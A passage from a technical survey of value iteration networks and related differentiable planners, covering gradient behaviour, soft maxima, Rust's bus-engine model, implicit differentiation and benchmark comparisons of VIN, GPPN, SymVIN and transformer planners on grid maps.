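These formulas also show how imitation learning changes the reward map. Suppose the final layer uses the action values directly as scores, and the network gives the expert's move a probability of 0.3 and one wrong move 0.7. A gradient step then raises the expert's action value and lowers the other by the same amount. To do this, it adds reward along the best plan that begins with the expert's move and removes reward along the best plan that begins with the wrong move. In cells that both plans visit equally often and equally soon, the two changes cancel.

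A network with K layers computes only the first K terms of the series. With three layers, the last entry in the corridor table's top row is 0 instead of 0.729. An agent in cell 1 then has no useful value to act on, and training examples from that cell give no gradient for the goal's reward. Even with enough layers, the gradient can shrink or grow with distance. Over 80 layers, a weight of 0.9 per step reduces it to about 0.0002 of its original size, and a weight of 1.1 makes it about 2,000 times as large.

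### A smooth maximum

One way to avoid both ties and the all-or-nothing gradient is to replace the maximum over n actions with a smooth function:

soft maximum = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The sum runs over the n actions, log is the natural logarithm, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The sum is at least its largest term and at most n times that term, so the result lies between max Q and max Q + τ log n. As τ approaches zero, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary one.

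Its derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is

exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The derivatives are given by the softmax function from the VIN's final layer, applied to Q/τ. They are positive and add up to 1, so they form a policy that gives better actions higher probabilities. In cell 1 of the corridor, going right is worth 0.729 and going left 0.656. With τ = 0.1, going right receives 67% of the gradient and going left 33%, while with τ = 0.01, going right receives 99.9%. The visit-count formula still holds if P describes the softmax policy instead of the greedy one, so rewards on slightly inferior routes receive some gradient.

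Value iteration with the soft maximum still converges. Because the derivatives are positive and add up to 1, the soft maximum cannot change by more than the largest change among the action values, and the contraction argument works as before. To see how far the new limit lies from the true values, let d be the largest difference between the two. One soft update adds at most τ log n to the result of an ordinary update, and an ordinary update shrinks the existing difference to at most γd. So d ≤ γd + τ log n, which gives

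d ≤ τ log n / (1 − γ)

With eight moves, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 2.1. The difference reaches the bound when all actions are always equally good, but then it is the same in every state and does not affect the plan. In other cases, a high temperature can change the plan because the soft maximum gives extra value to cells with many good moves. A detour through open ground can then get a higher value than a shorter route through a narrow passage.

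Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari (2026), in *ViterbiPlanNet*, tested whether training through a smoothed planner is better than adding a planner afterwards. Their network receives the first and last scenes of an instructional video and predicts the steps in between. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which, like value iteration, finds the best sequence by repeated maximisation. On three-step plans, the network predicted the whole sequence correctly in 32.5% of cases without the algorithm and in 33.0% when the ordinary algorithm corrected its output after training. Training through the smoothed version and using the ordinary one at test time raised this to 38.1%. Smoothing is needed because the algorithm outputs a sequence of choices, which otherwise has no useful gradient, whereas a VIN passes on values and so can train with the ordinary maximum.

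### Rust's bus engines

Economists were using gradient methods to fit planners to observed decisions decades before the VIN. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust wanted to use ten years of records on 104 buses to infer the costs that would make these decisions optimal. He called this the "inverse" of the usual planning problem.

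The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The recorded replacements happened at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, whereas they would all happen at the same threshold if mileage alone determined the best decision. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also knew about monthly costs that the records omit, such as a failing component or a shortage of free service bays. These costs follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. With this distribution, the expected value of the better option is exactly the soft maximum with τ = 1, so the smoothing in Rust's model represents information that the observer lacks. The derivatives of the soft maximum are the probabilities of keeping and replacing the engine.

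Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has two loops. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for the current guess of the costs. The outer loop compares the resulting choice probabilities with Zurcher's decisions and uses the gradient to improve the guess. A model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 fitted the decisions significantly better than one with a discount factor of 0, in which Zurcher considers only the current month. The data could not determine the absolute level of the operating costs, since adding a constant to the cost of both options does not change any decision. A VIN's learned rewards are ambiguous in a similar way.

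With a discount factor of 0.9999, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 46,000 ordinary updates, so Rust switched to Newton's method after some ordinary updates. Each Newton step solves a system of linear equations with the matrix I − γP, which also appears in the gradient formula, so the derivatives come as a by-product. On an IBM PC, the inner loop took about a minute and one full evaluation of the fit took about four. *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models* (Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues, 2015) later compared this combined method with value iteration alone on the same model. With a discount factor of 0.995, a full estimation took nearly 750,000 updates by value iteration alone, but only about 145 updates and 55 Newton steps with the combined method. A Newton step has to solve for all states together, which is easy for 90 mileage intervals but takes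 a lot of computation for very large state spaces.

In computer science, inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Efficient Inference For Inverse Reinforcement Learning And Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) covers a widely used version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, along with models like Rust's. The two are related through the soft maximum. Under the softmax policy, the probability of an action is exp((Q − V)/τ), where V is the soft maximum. If moves have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, Q is the reward plus the next state's V. When we multiply the probabilities along a route, the values of the intermediate states cancel. Among routes with the same start and end, each route's probability is then proportional to exp(total reward/τ), as maximum entropy methods assume of an expert's behaviour.

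### Unrolling and implicit differentiation

A VIN approximates the solution to the Bellman equation by running K layers of value iteration, whereas Rust's inner loop solves the equation exactly. Tamar and colleagues trained the VIN by ordinary backpropagation through all K layers. This approach, called unrolling, gives the exact gradient of what the network computed, whether or not the values had converged. It stores every layer's results, so its memory use grows in proportion to K.

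Storing every layer's values for the backward pass can take a lot of memory. In *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022) trained VINs with 100 action channels on batches of 32 maps. On maps of 49 × 49 cells, 80 layers produce about 610 million action values per batch. Keeping them all at four bytes each would take 2.5 GB, and planners with more complicated layers need several times as much. Storing only some of the layers and recomputing the rest during the backward pass saves memory but takes more time.

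Implicit differentiation avoids storing the layers at all. It starts from the equation that the final values satisfy,

V = f(V, θ)

Here f is one planning layer and θ stands for everything that training adjusts, including the reward map. Suppose θ changes by a small amount dθ. The values change by some dV, for two reasons. The layer itself has changed, and so have the values that go into it:

dV = J dV + B dθ

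J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input values, and B contains the derivatives with respect to θ. Collecting the dV terms gives

dV = (I − J)^−1 B dθ

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the final values. The loss then changes by gᵀdV, where ᵀ marks the transpose. Computing the inverse would be wasteful, because J has a row and a column for every cell, which makes 5.8 million entries on a 49 × 49 map. We only need its product with g, so we define wᵀ = gᵀ(I − J)^−1. Multiplying both sides by I − J and transposing gives a linear equation:

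w = Jᵀw + g

This equation has the same form as a Bellman equation without the maximum, so we can solve it by the same kind of iteration. We start with w = 0, substitute it into the right-hand side to get the next w, and repeat until w stops changing. Each repetition requires one backward pass through a single layer. The gradient for θ is then Bᵀw. The memory needed does not depend on how many updates produced V.

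In the corridor, J is γP. If the loss depends only on cell 1's value, with derivative 1, then g = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the successive results for w are

(1, 0, 0, 0)
(1, 0.9, 0, 0)
(1, 0.9, 0.81, 0)
(1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729)

The last line is the top row of the visit-count table. Values propagate from the goal to the agent in the forward pass, and visit counts propagate in the opposite direction in the backward pass.

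Unrolling does almost the same arithmetic as implicit differentiation. It also multiplies by Jᵀ, once per layer, and adds up the contributions, but it evaluates the derivatives at each layer's values from the forward pass, whereas implicit differentiation evaluates them all at the final values. Once the values have converged, the two methods give nearly the same gradient.

### When the backward iteration converges

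The formula requires I − J to be invertible, a condition that *DEFlow* (2026) states for implicit models in general. This is not enough for a planner, because its layers may still not converge to the solution. For example, a single cell with the update V ← 2V + r has the solution V = −r, and the formula gives a derivative of −1 with respect to r. But layers that start from zero produce r, 3r, 7r and so on, which never approach −r, so the formula gives the gradient of a value that the network does not compute.

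The backward iteration converges under the same condition that guarantees convergence of a VIN's values, which is that c, the largest sum of absolute weights in W_V for any action, is below 1. Each row of J contains the kernel of the action that had the highest value in that cell. Multiplying w by Jᵀ therefore passes each cell's entry to its neighbours, multiplied by that kernel's weights, and the absolute values of the passed amounts add up to at most c times that of the original entry. Each repetition then reduces the difference between successive results for w to at most c times its previous size. After M repetitions, the absolute errors in w add up to at most c^M/(1 − c) times the sum of the absolute entries of g. The condition also works for the soft maximum, because each row of J is then a weighted average of the kernels.

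The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the corridor with cell 5 fixed at 0, a weight of 1.1 for moving right causes no trouble because every route ends after at most four moves. Designers could enforce the condition by scaling down any kernel whose sum is too large, but this would also limit the effective planning horizon.

Implicit differentiation also assumes that the forward pass has nearly converged. With the ordinary maximum, J depends only on which action has the highest value in each cell, so it is already exact once the greedy policy is correct everywhere. In the corridor, this happens after three updates. But g and the gradient for the kernels also depend on the values, and cell 1's value is still 0 at that point.

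### What happened in planning networks

Zhao and colleagues compared unrolling with implicit differentiation in three planners: the plain VIN; SymVIN, which builds in the symmetry of maps under rotation and reflection; and ConvGPPN, a gated planner that replaces the maximum with a learned recurrent unit. They trained on 10,000 maps per task, using graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. The route-planning maps were 15, 27 or 49 cells wide, with some further tests at 75. Each planner ran 30, 50 or 80 forward updates. The implicit versions solved the backward equation with 15 iterations of Anderson acceleration, which combines earlier results to converge faster.

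The implicit version saved memory and time, as expected. The unrolled gated planner ran out of memory with 80 layers on 27 × 27 maps and with 50 or more on 49 × 49 maps, while the implicit version trained in every setting. On 75 × 75 maps with 120 forward updates, the implicit version reached a success rate of almost 100%. Its backward pass took the same time as the number of forward updates grew.

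About 15 backward iterations were enough for all map sizes from 15 to 49. With three-by-three kernels, that many iterations carry a gradient only about 15 cells, much less than the width of the largest maps. This probably worked because these planners output a move for every cell, so the loss supplies gradients all over the map and no gradient has to travel across it.

The effect on success rates was mixed. The table shows success rates (%) on four other tasks, averaged over five training runs at each of the three depths. In the first three tasks, a robot arm with two joints has to avoid obstacles, and the map's axes are the two joint angles. In the "workspace" task, the network has to work out this map from an image. In visual navigation, it has to build the map from panoramic pictures.

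| Planner and gradient method | Arm, 18 × 18 | Arm, 36 × 36 | Arm, workspace | Visual navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN, unrolled | 89.7 | 74.8 | 81.0 | 66.1 |
| VIN, implicit | 80.5 | 56.3 | 77.2 | 62.5 |
| SymVIN, unrolled | 55.2 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 96.0 |
| SymVIN, implicit | 99.6 | 98.5 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| Gated planner, unrolled | 79.7 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 81.8 |
| Gated planner, implicit | 97.3 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 98.9 |

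The gated planner improved on every task, mostly because fewer training runs failed. On the 18 × 18 arm task, the standard deviation across its runs fell from 20.7 to 0.7 percentage points. SymVIN averaged 55.2% on that task, with a standard deviation of 49.5 points, which means some runs succeeded almost completely and others failed almost completely. SymVIN's implicit version had no such failures on the two arm tasks with a given map but still had some on the other two.

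The plain VIN got worse on all four tasks, although the drop in visual navigation is small compared with the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues observe that the plain VIN's values settle quickly and that extra layers disturb it little, so there was less instability to remove, but this does not explain why it got worse. Possibly, unrolled training can tune the weights to rank moves correctly after exactly K layers, whereas implicit training relies on the values having converged. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that learned kernels lose the convergence guarantee, and when they added a penalty on large entries in J, the implicit VIN's success rate fell further.

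They also found that unrolling works better with few forward updates, such as 10, because the values are then too far from convergence for the other method to work well. On maps larger than those used in training, the two methods did about equally well, which makes sense because they differ only in how the network learns. Researchers have since trained planning networks thousands of layers deep, so memory is not an absolute barrier to unrolling.

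### Shorter gradients in later networks

Deep equilibrium models, which define their output as the fixed point of a general-purpose layer, commonly use the same technique outside planning. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, cites a language model of this type that matched a conventional one while using about a third of the memory for intermediate results. But a general-purpose layer has no discount factor to make it a contraction, and *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes that such a layer may have no fixed point, or several. *i-DEQ* (2026) describes backpropagation through these models as relatively unstable and lists remedies such as penalties on J, approximate gradients, and constraints on the network's structure that make exact gradients computable.

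Many recent models use an approximation that takes less computation, called the one-step gradient. The solution of the backward equation can be written as the series w = g + Jᵀg + (Jᵀ)²g + …, and the one-step gradient keeps only g. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) used it to train a small network that solves puzzles, including mazes, by updating its internal state many times. The justification for the approximation assumes that the state reaches a fixed point, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that this assumption can fail in that model, with serious consequences. *Less is More* (2025) dropped the assumption. Its network performs several rounds of updates without gradients and then backpropagates through one complete round.

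In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) varied only how far back gradients reach in a network that fills in missing operators in arithmetic expressions. An intermediate length worked best on problems unlike the training data, solving 71.2% of them. A different arrangement that passed gradients through the same number of updates solved only 17.9%, so the length alone does not determine the result. Each setting had a single training run. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), halving the reach of the gradients lowered accuracy for every network size tested on 30 × 30 mazes with solutions of 100 to 140 cells.

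Very short gradients can still work on mazes. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) used the one-step gradient to train a model that solved 93.1% of a set of hard 30 × 30 mazes after training on about 1,000 examples. Their training data mark the whole correct path, so cells all over the maze receive a direct training signal, and the model's layers can connect distant cells in one step. A VIN that learns only from the move at the agent's cell has neither advantage. In the corridor, the one-step gradient for cell 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the goal's reward gets no credit for the value of reaching the goal.

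## Does building in value iteration help a network plan on unseen maps?

A shortest-path program has already solved every map in an imitation-learning data set, and a large enough network can reproduce its solutions without planning. Testing whether a network plans therefore requires maps that were not in its training data. The network should cope with a new arrangement of obstacles if it has learned a planning procedure, but it should often fail if it has only learned which moves are common.

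### The first grid experiments

Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with two networks they called reactive because these networks go from observation to action without a planning step. One followed the design of networks that had recently learned to play Atari games, with five convolutional layers and two steps that shrink the image. The other used a design from image segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Its first-layer kernels span the whole map, so the goal can influence every cell at once. All three networks learned by imitation and then steered an agent across new maps with random obstacles. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting anything. The table also gives the share of test positions in which the network's move differed from the expert's.

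| Map | VIN: success | VIN: differing moves | Atari-style: success | Atari-style: differing moves | Segmentation-style: success | Segmentation-style: differing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 97.9% | 2% | 97.3% | 1% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 5% | 87.6% | 10% | 88.3% | 7% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 11% | 74.2% | 13% | 76.6% | 9% |

The VIN's lead grows with map size, but its accuracy on single moves does not explain why. On the largest maps, the segmentation-style network disagreed with the expert less often than the VIN did, yet failed in almost a quarter of its runs.

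Many moves that differ from the expert's are harmless. Suppose the goal lies ten columns east and four rows north across open ground. A shortest path can take its four diagonal moves at any point, which gives at least 210 equally short paths. The expert demonstrates only one of them, so a network that follows another scores worse on matching the expert's moves even though its path is just as short.

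A rough calculation shows how much the kind of error matters. If every route had 15 moves, errors were independent, and any error ruined the run, an error rate of 11% would give a success rate of 0.89^15, or 17%, far below the VIN's 97%. A success rate of 97% allows fatal errors on only about 0.2% of moves. The segmentation-style network's success rate of 76.6% corresponds to fatal errors on 1.8% of moves, nearly nine times as many.

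Tamar and colleagues attribute the difference to the planning structure, which concentrates the VIN's errors on the less important parts of a route. This fits how a VIN chooses moves. Two moves that lead to the goal about equally well have similar action values, so the network easily confuses them. A move into an obstacle has a much lower value. A reactive network can match most of the expert's moves by heading roughly towards the goal, but it goes wrong where the route has to turn away from it, and one such mistake can end the run.

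However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning, because the networks differ in many ways. On 28 × 28 maps, for example, the segmentation-style network has more than 900,000 weights and the VIN about 4,300. Tamar and colleagues point out that ordinary overfitting would also have spoiled the reactive networks' predictions of single moves on the test maps. That is a fair argument, but it does not show which feature of the VIN is responsible.

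A hierarchical VIN plans at two scales. It first plans on a copy of the map at half the resolution, then passes the resulting values to an ordinary VIN as an extra input. This lets information from the goal cross the map in fewer updates. On 28 × 28 maps, the hierarchical VIN succeeded 98.1% of the time with K = 16, compared with 97% for the plain VIN with K = 36.

### Rewards, Mars, a particle and web pages

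The VIN also outperformed a convolutional network in a reinforcement-learning experiment, which used no expert. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal, so training began with goals one step away and moved them farther away as the results improved. On new 8 × 8 maps, the VIN reached the goal in 90.9% of runs and the convolutional network in 86.9%. On 16 × 16 maps, the success rates were 82.5% and 33.1%, although the convolutional network had twice as many training iterations.

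In the experiment with photographs of Mars, the VIN had to infer obstacles, defined as cells with slopes of 10 degrees or more, from grey-scale images. Its routes succeeded 84.8% of the time, 5.5 percentage points below the planner with a trained obstacle detector, so it can learn what to avoid from routes alone. Tamar and colleagues did not run a reactive network on these images, so the result does not show how much the built-in planner contributed.

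In the task of pushing a particle between obstacles, the networks were trained on 200 layouts and tested on 40 others. The value iteration network's (VIN's) average final distance from the goal was 0.30 on the training layouts and 0.35 on the new ones. A reactive network's average rose from 0.39 to 0.59. The VIN had an initial advantage because its transition kernels began with hand-set weights for moves on a grid.

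The gains were smallest in a web navigation task, where the agent had to follow links through a version of Wikipedia for schools, which has over 6,000 pages, to find the page that a four-sentence query came from. The VIN planned on a small graph of the main categories, less than 3% of the site, and used the result to help a reactive network choose links. A run counted as a success if each correct link was among the network's four highest-ranked choices.

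Starting from the site's root page, the VIN solved 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the reactive network 1,025. From random pages, where the agent may first have to go back up the category tree, the VIN solved 346 of 4,000 and the reactive network 304. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. On the full Wikipedia, the VIN found the shortest route to 30.4% of the targets and the reactive network to 27.8%. But the VIN left the correct link out of its top four choices slightly more often than the reactive network did, in 26.1% of cases against 24.4%.

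### Depth or shared weights?

A VIN for 16 × 16 maps has 20 planning layers, while the reactive networks have only a few layers in total, so depth alone might explain the VIN's better results. The version of the VIN with separate weights in each layer tests this, because it has the same depth and the same maximum over actions. On 16 × 16 maps, it succeeded 91.9% of the time with a fifth of the data, compared with 98.2% for the version with shared weights. With half the data, the figures were 95.2% and 99.4%.

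Repeating the same update clearly helps, especially when data are scarce. Depth and the layout of the layers also matter, since the version with separate weights did better with a fifth of the data than either reactive network did with all of it. With all the data, both versions differed from the expert in 5% of moves, so this is another case in which networks with equal accuracy on single moves had unequal success. Both versions take a maximum over actions and pass on a single value per cell, so the test does not measure the effect of that feature of the Bellman update.

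### Gated path planning networks

Lee and colleagues removed exactly that feature. Their gated path planning network (GPPN) replaces the maximum with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent unit from 1997. Where a VIN keeps one value per cell, the GPPN keeps two lists of 150 numbers, a memory c and an output h. One update of a cell works as follows:

x = weighted sum of the outputs h in the surrounding F × F cells

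c_new = f · c_old + i · m

h_new = o · tanh(c_new)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The unit uses x and the cell's previous output to compute m, the proposed new content of the memory, and the gates f, i and o. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Gate f controls how much of the old memory stays, i how much new content enters, and o how much of the memory the neighbouring cells can read. In the version Lee and colleagues ran, x is a single number, so the neighbourhood influences a cell through only one number per update. The network receives the map only at the start, so each cell's memory has to hold the information about obstacles that later updates use.

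The gates make training easier. Along the direct path from old memory to new, each update multiplies the gradient by f. When f is 0.99, about 74% of the gradient remains after 30 updates, compared with 4% when f is 0.9. The outputs also stay between −1 and 1, unlike a VIN's values, which can grow without limit.

Lee and colleagues tested both networks on new 15 × 15 mazes under three rules of movement. The agent could move in four directions, in eight, or by driving forward and turning on the spot. The researchers trained both networks on the correct moves for all cells at once and gave the VIN 600 action channels so that the two had similar numbers of weights. The table shows the percentage of starting positions from which each network found a shortest path.

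| Training mazes | Four moves: VIN | Four moves: GPPN | Eight moves: VIN | Eight moves: GPPN | Drive and turn: VIN | Drive and turn: GPPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | 97.8 | 88.1 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| 25,000 | 93.9 | 99.2 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| 100,000 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

The GPPN outperformed the VIN in every column. Under the first two rules, the VIN was furthest behind with only 10,000 mazes, although its structure should give it an advantage when there is little data if it acts as useful prior knowledge. Under the driving rule, the gap was small throughout and slightly narrower with less data. The GPPN also learned faster. With four moves, it reached 95% within five passes through the training data, which the VIN never did. On mazes from the video game Doom, where the networks received only first-person views, the GPPN found shortest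 paths from 94.1% of positions and the VIN from 79.0%.

Lee and colleagues concluded that a good path planner does not need the VIN's built-in assumptions and that general gated networks work better. But the GPPN, like value iteration, applies the same local update to every cell, with the same weights each time, and repeats it until information from the goal has spread. So the experiment counts against only the maximum and the single value per cell, since the better-performing GPPN keeps the rest of the design.

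### Is the structure at fault, or the training?

A network can fail because no setting of its weights solves the task or because gradient descent does not find one that does. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that difficult training might be hiding a benefit of the VIN's structure. They investigated this with a third network, the Hyper-VIN, which predicts separate kernels for each cell from the map. It can represent moves that a wall blocks, so it could in principle learn exact value iteration. They trained each network seven times with 20 updates and fewer channels than before. The table gives the mean percentage of shortest paths, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

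| | Four moves | Drive and turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-VIN | 75.1 (11.4) | 77.6 (1.9) |
| VIN | 85.8 (6.6) | 97.8 (0.1) |
| GPPN | 98.9 (0.2) | 98.1 (0.9) |
| Exact value iteration | 94.2 | 85.1 |

With four moves, the Hyper-VIN scored 19 points below an algorithm it could have carried out exactly, so the failure must come from training. The ordinary VIN's results also depended heavily on its random initial weights, while the GPPN's hardly varied.

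Other results suggest the same cause. With three-by-three kernels and four moves, increasing the number of updates from 20 to 30 lowered the VIN's score from 93.4% to 71.2%, although extra updates do no harm in exact value iteration. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024) reports that on 15 × 15 mazes with routes of at most 30 steps, a 100-layer VIN succeeded 0.7% of the time, while a 100-layer GPPN succeeded 99.3% of the time.

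The two designs also differ in how they handle walls. A GPPN cell can store the fact that it is a wall and close its output gate so that no value passes through it, whereas a VIN can only discourage routes through walls with penalties. The GPPN is therefore more flexible as well as easier to train, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these two advantages.

With four moves available, the exact algorithm found shortest paths from only 94.2% of positions, presumably because 20 updates do not carry the goal's value to the most distant cells. The VIN, which is modelled on that algorithm, came close to this score, with a best result of 93.9% in the main experiment, also with 20 updates. The GPPN's 99.2% came from kernels 11 cells wide, which carry information up to five cells per update. With three-by-three kernels and 20 updates, the GPPN scored 97.4%, which reduces its lead over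 the VIN from 5.3 points to 4.

Under the driving rule, the VIN did better than the GPPN at all five depths when both used three-by-three kernels. With 20 updates it also beat exact value iteration by almost 13 points. Lee and colleagues could not explain why the VIN suits this rule so well. Perhaps its latent MDP ignores the time spent turning, which would let values spread across the map in fewer updates than the real task takes steps.

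The results support the conclusion that a network can plan on new mazes of a familiar kind without the Bellman maximum, and that the original VIN is hard to train. This is narrower than the conclusion Lee and colleagues drew. The results do not show that Bellman structure is a handicap in general. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a network that follows the Bellman update more closely than the GPPN outperformed it.

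### Building in symmetry

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*, found a large improvement when they built a further assumption, symmetry under rotation and reflection, into a VIN. This suggests that building in assumptions is not harmful in itself. Rotating a map by a quarter turn or reflecting it does the same to its shortest paths. Value iteration respects this symmetry exactly, because updating the values and then rotating them gives the same result as rotating first. An ordinary VIN treats all positions on the map alike but has to learn each direction of movement separately.

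SymVIN removes this duplication by tying the weights. In the simplest case, with four moves and three-by-three kernels, a VIN has 4 × 9 = 36 transition weights. In SymVIN, rotating the kernel for moving north gives the kernels for west, south and east. The northward kernel must also equal its own mirror image, which leaves six of its nine weights free, so six numbers determine all 36. Each training example for one direction also trains the kernels for the others.

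The table shows success rates (%) on new maps after training on 10,000 others. ConvGPPN is a version of the GPPN that uses only convolutions, and SymGPPN adds the symmetry to it. In the arm task, opposite edges of the map connect because joint angles are circular.

| | 15 × 15 | 28 × 28 | 50 × 50 | Visual navigation | Arm, 18 × 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 67.0 | 67.6 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
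| SymVIN | 99.0 | 98.1 | 86.2 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| GPPN | 96.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 2.6 |
| ConvGPPN | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| SymGPPN | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

On 15 × 15 maps, adding symmetry raised the VIN's score from 67% to 99%, above that of the original GPPN. The symmetric version still used the maximum, so the maximum alone cannot explain the original VIN's poor result. Gates do not guarantee easy training either, since the GPPN scored 2.6% on the arm task. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to gradients that vanished once the edges of the map were joined.

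SymVIN worked better with eight numbers per cell, one for each combination of rotation and reflection, even though in theory a cell's value is a single number that stays the same when the map is rotated. This supports the suspicion that one number per cell is too few. The researchers explain that reducing the information to a single number after every update creates an unnecessary bottleneck.

They also trained networks on 15 × 15 maps and tested them on maps up to 99 cells wide, raising the number of updates from 30 to about 140. SymVIN did better than the VIN, although its results varied more. The original GPPN tended to diverge as the number of updates grew. A GPPN learns to plan over a fixed number of steps, and nothing in its design prevents further steps from changing a finished plan. SymGPPN did best, and its results varied little.

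The VIN's 67% is surprisingly low, since Lee and colleagues measured a success rate of 90.6% with the same map size and number of training maps, though the maps themselves and the training settings differed. Because results vary this much between laboratories, a VIN's score in any single comparison is weak evidence of the best the design can do.

### Attention and unfamiliar maps

Tamar et al. and Lee et al. drew their test maps from the same random generators as their training maps, so the networks had already seen thousands of maps with similar patterns, though not the test maps themselves. A network that had learned a general planning method should also cope with more obstacles or with the floor plan of a real building. Chaplot, Pathak and Malik tested this in *Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers* (2021), along with a new design called the Spatial Planning Transformer (SPT).

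Convolutional planners pass information only between nearby cells. A transformer uses attention, which scores how relevant every other cell is to a given cell and takes a weighted average of their contents. If no obstacle lies between two distant cells, the network can compute one cell's distance to the goal directly from the other's. The number of steps needed should then depend on how many obstacles there are, not on how many cells the route crosses. The SPT predicts every cell's distance to the goal, using five layers for all map sizes. Attention needs a lot of memory on large maps, because a 50 × 50 map has 2,500 cells and therefore 6.25 million pairs to compare.

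All three planners trained on 100,000 maps with at most five obstacles each. The harder test maps had 15 to 20 obstacles or came from scans of real buildings. The table shows the percentage of chosen moves that were optimal. Any optimal move counted as correct, even if it differed from an expert's.

| Test maps | VIN | GPPN | SPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15, like the training maps | 86.2 | 97.1 | 99.1 |
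| 15 × 15, more obstacles | 49.1 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| 15 × 15, real buildings | 49.9 | 90.1 | 96.0 |
| 50 × 50, like the training maps | 80.8 | 92.0 | 99.4 |
| 50 × 50, more obstacles | 70.6 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| 50 × 50, real buildings | 71.2 | 88.3 | 95.4 |

The VIN, which is closest to value iteration, generalized worst to unfamiliar maps. On the small ones, its accuracy fell by more than 36 points, compared with about 7 for the GPPN and 3 to 6 for the SPT. This is the strongest evidence that the original VIN does not learn a general planning algorithm. Its learned penalties may suit only the density of obstacles in the training maps.

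The test favoured the SPT in one respect, because Chaplot and colleagues limited the VIN and the GPPN to about the same running time as the SPT. This allowed them only 30 and 20 updates respectively on 30 × 30 maps. The test also measured single moves rather than whole routes, and a few bad moves can spoil a long route. In a separate test in simulated buildings, with finer movements and only part of the map visible, the agent reached its goal in 78.0% of runs with the SPT, 47.2% with the GPPN and 43.5% with the VIN.

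The GPPN lost its lead over the VIN when the planners had to work from camera images. A second network turned the images into a map and learned only from the errors in the resulting plan, while the planner's weights stayed fixed. In real buildings, 66.2% of moves were optimal with the SPT, 47.8% with the VIN and 45.7% with the GPPN. A conventional system that estimated depth from the images and then ran Dijkstra's algorithm scored 45.2%. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the SPT did less well than the convolutional planners in their work on implicit differentiation.

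### An outside benchmark and recent work

In *PathBench*, Toma, Hsueh and colleagues (2021) compared learned planners with classical ones on a common set of maps. They trained the networks on 64 × 64 maps with scattered obstacles, large blocks or house-like rooms. On 3,000 new maps of these kinds, the VIN succeeded 28.7% of the time and the GPPN 35.7%. The VIN's successful paths deviated from the shortest ones by 76%, compared with 6% for the GPPN's. Neither network ever reached the goal on city maps 512 cells wide or video-game maps of 800 to 1,200 cells. These maps were both unfamiliar and much larger than the training maps, so either difference, or both, could have caused the failures.

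The search algorithm A*, a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to guide its search towards the goal, solved every map. It was also faster on the 64 × 64 maps, taking 0.1 seconds against 0.6 for the VIN and 5.8 for the GPPN. Chaplot and colleagues had reported that the SPT was faster than their version of A* on 50 × 50 maps, taking 18 milliseconds against 295. These timings depend heavily on the hardware and the quality of the code. When the map is known, a learned planner has no advantage in reliability, and it is mainly useful when the map itself has to come from images.

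Most recent maze results come from networks without built-in value iteration, and they do not settle how much a built-in planner helps. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a transformer trained on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells wrote correct plans for 80% of 1,000 new mazes from the same generator. It was trained on 100 times as many maps as the first VIN, but its mazes were larger and it received them as text. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a looped network that solved new 39 × 39 mazes almost perfectly when applied repeatedly along the route, but did less well on 99 × 99 mazes.

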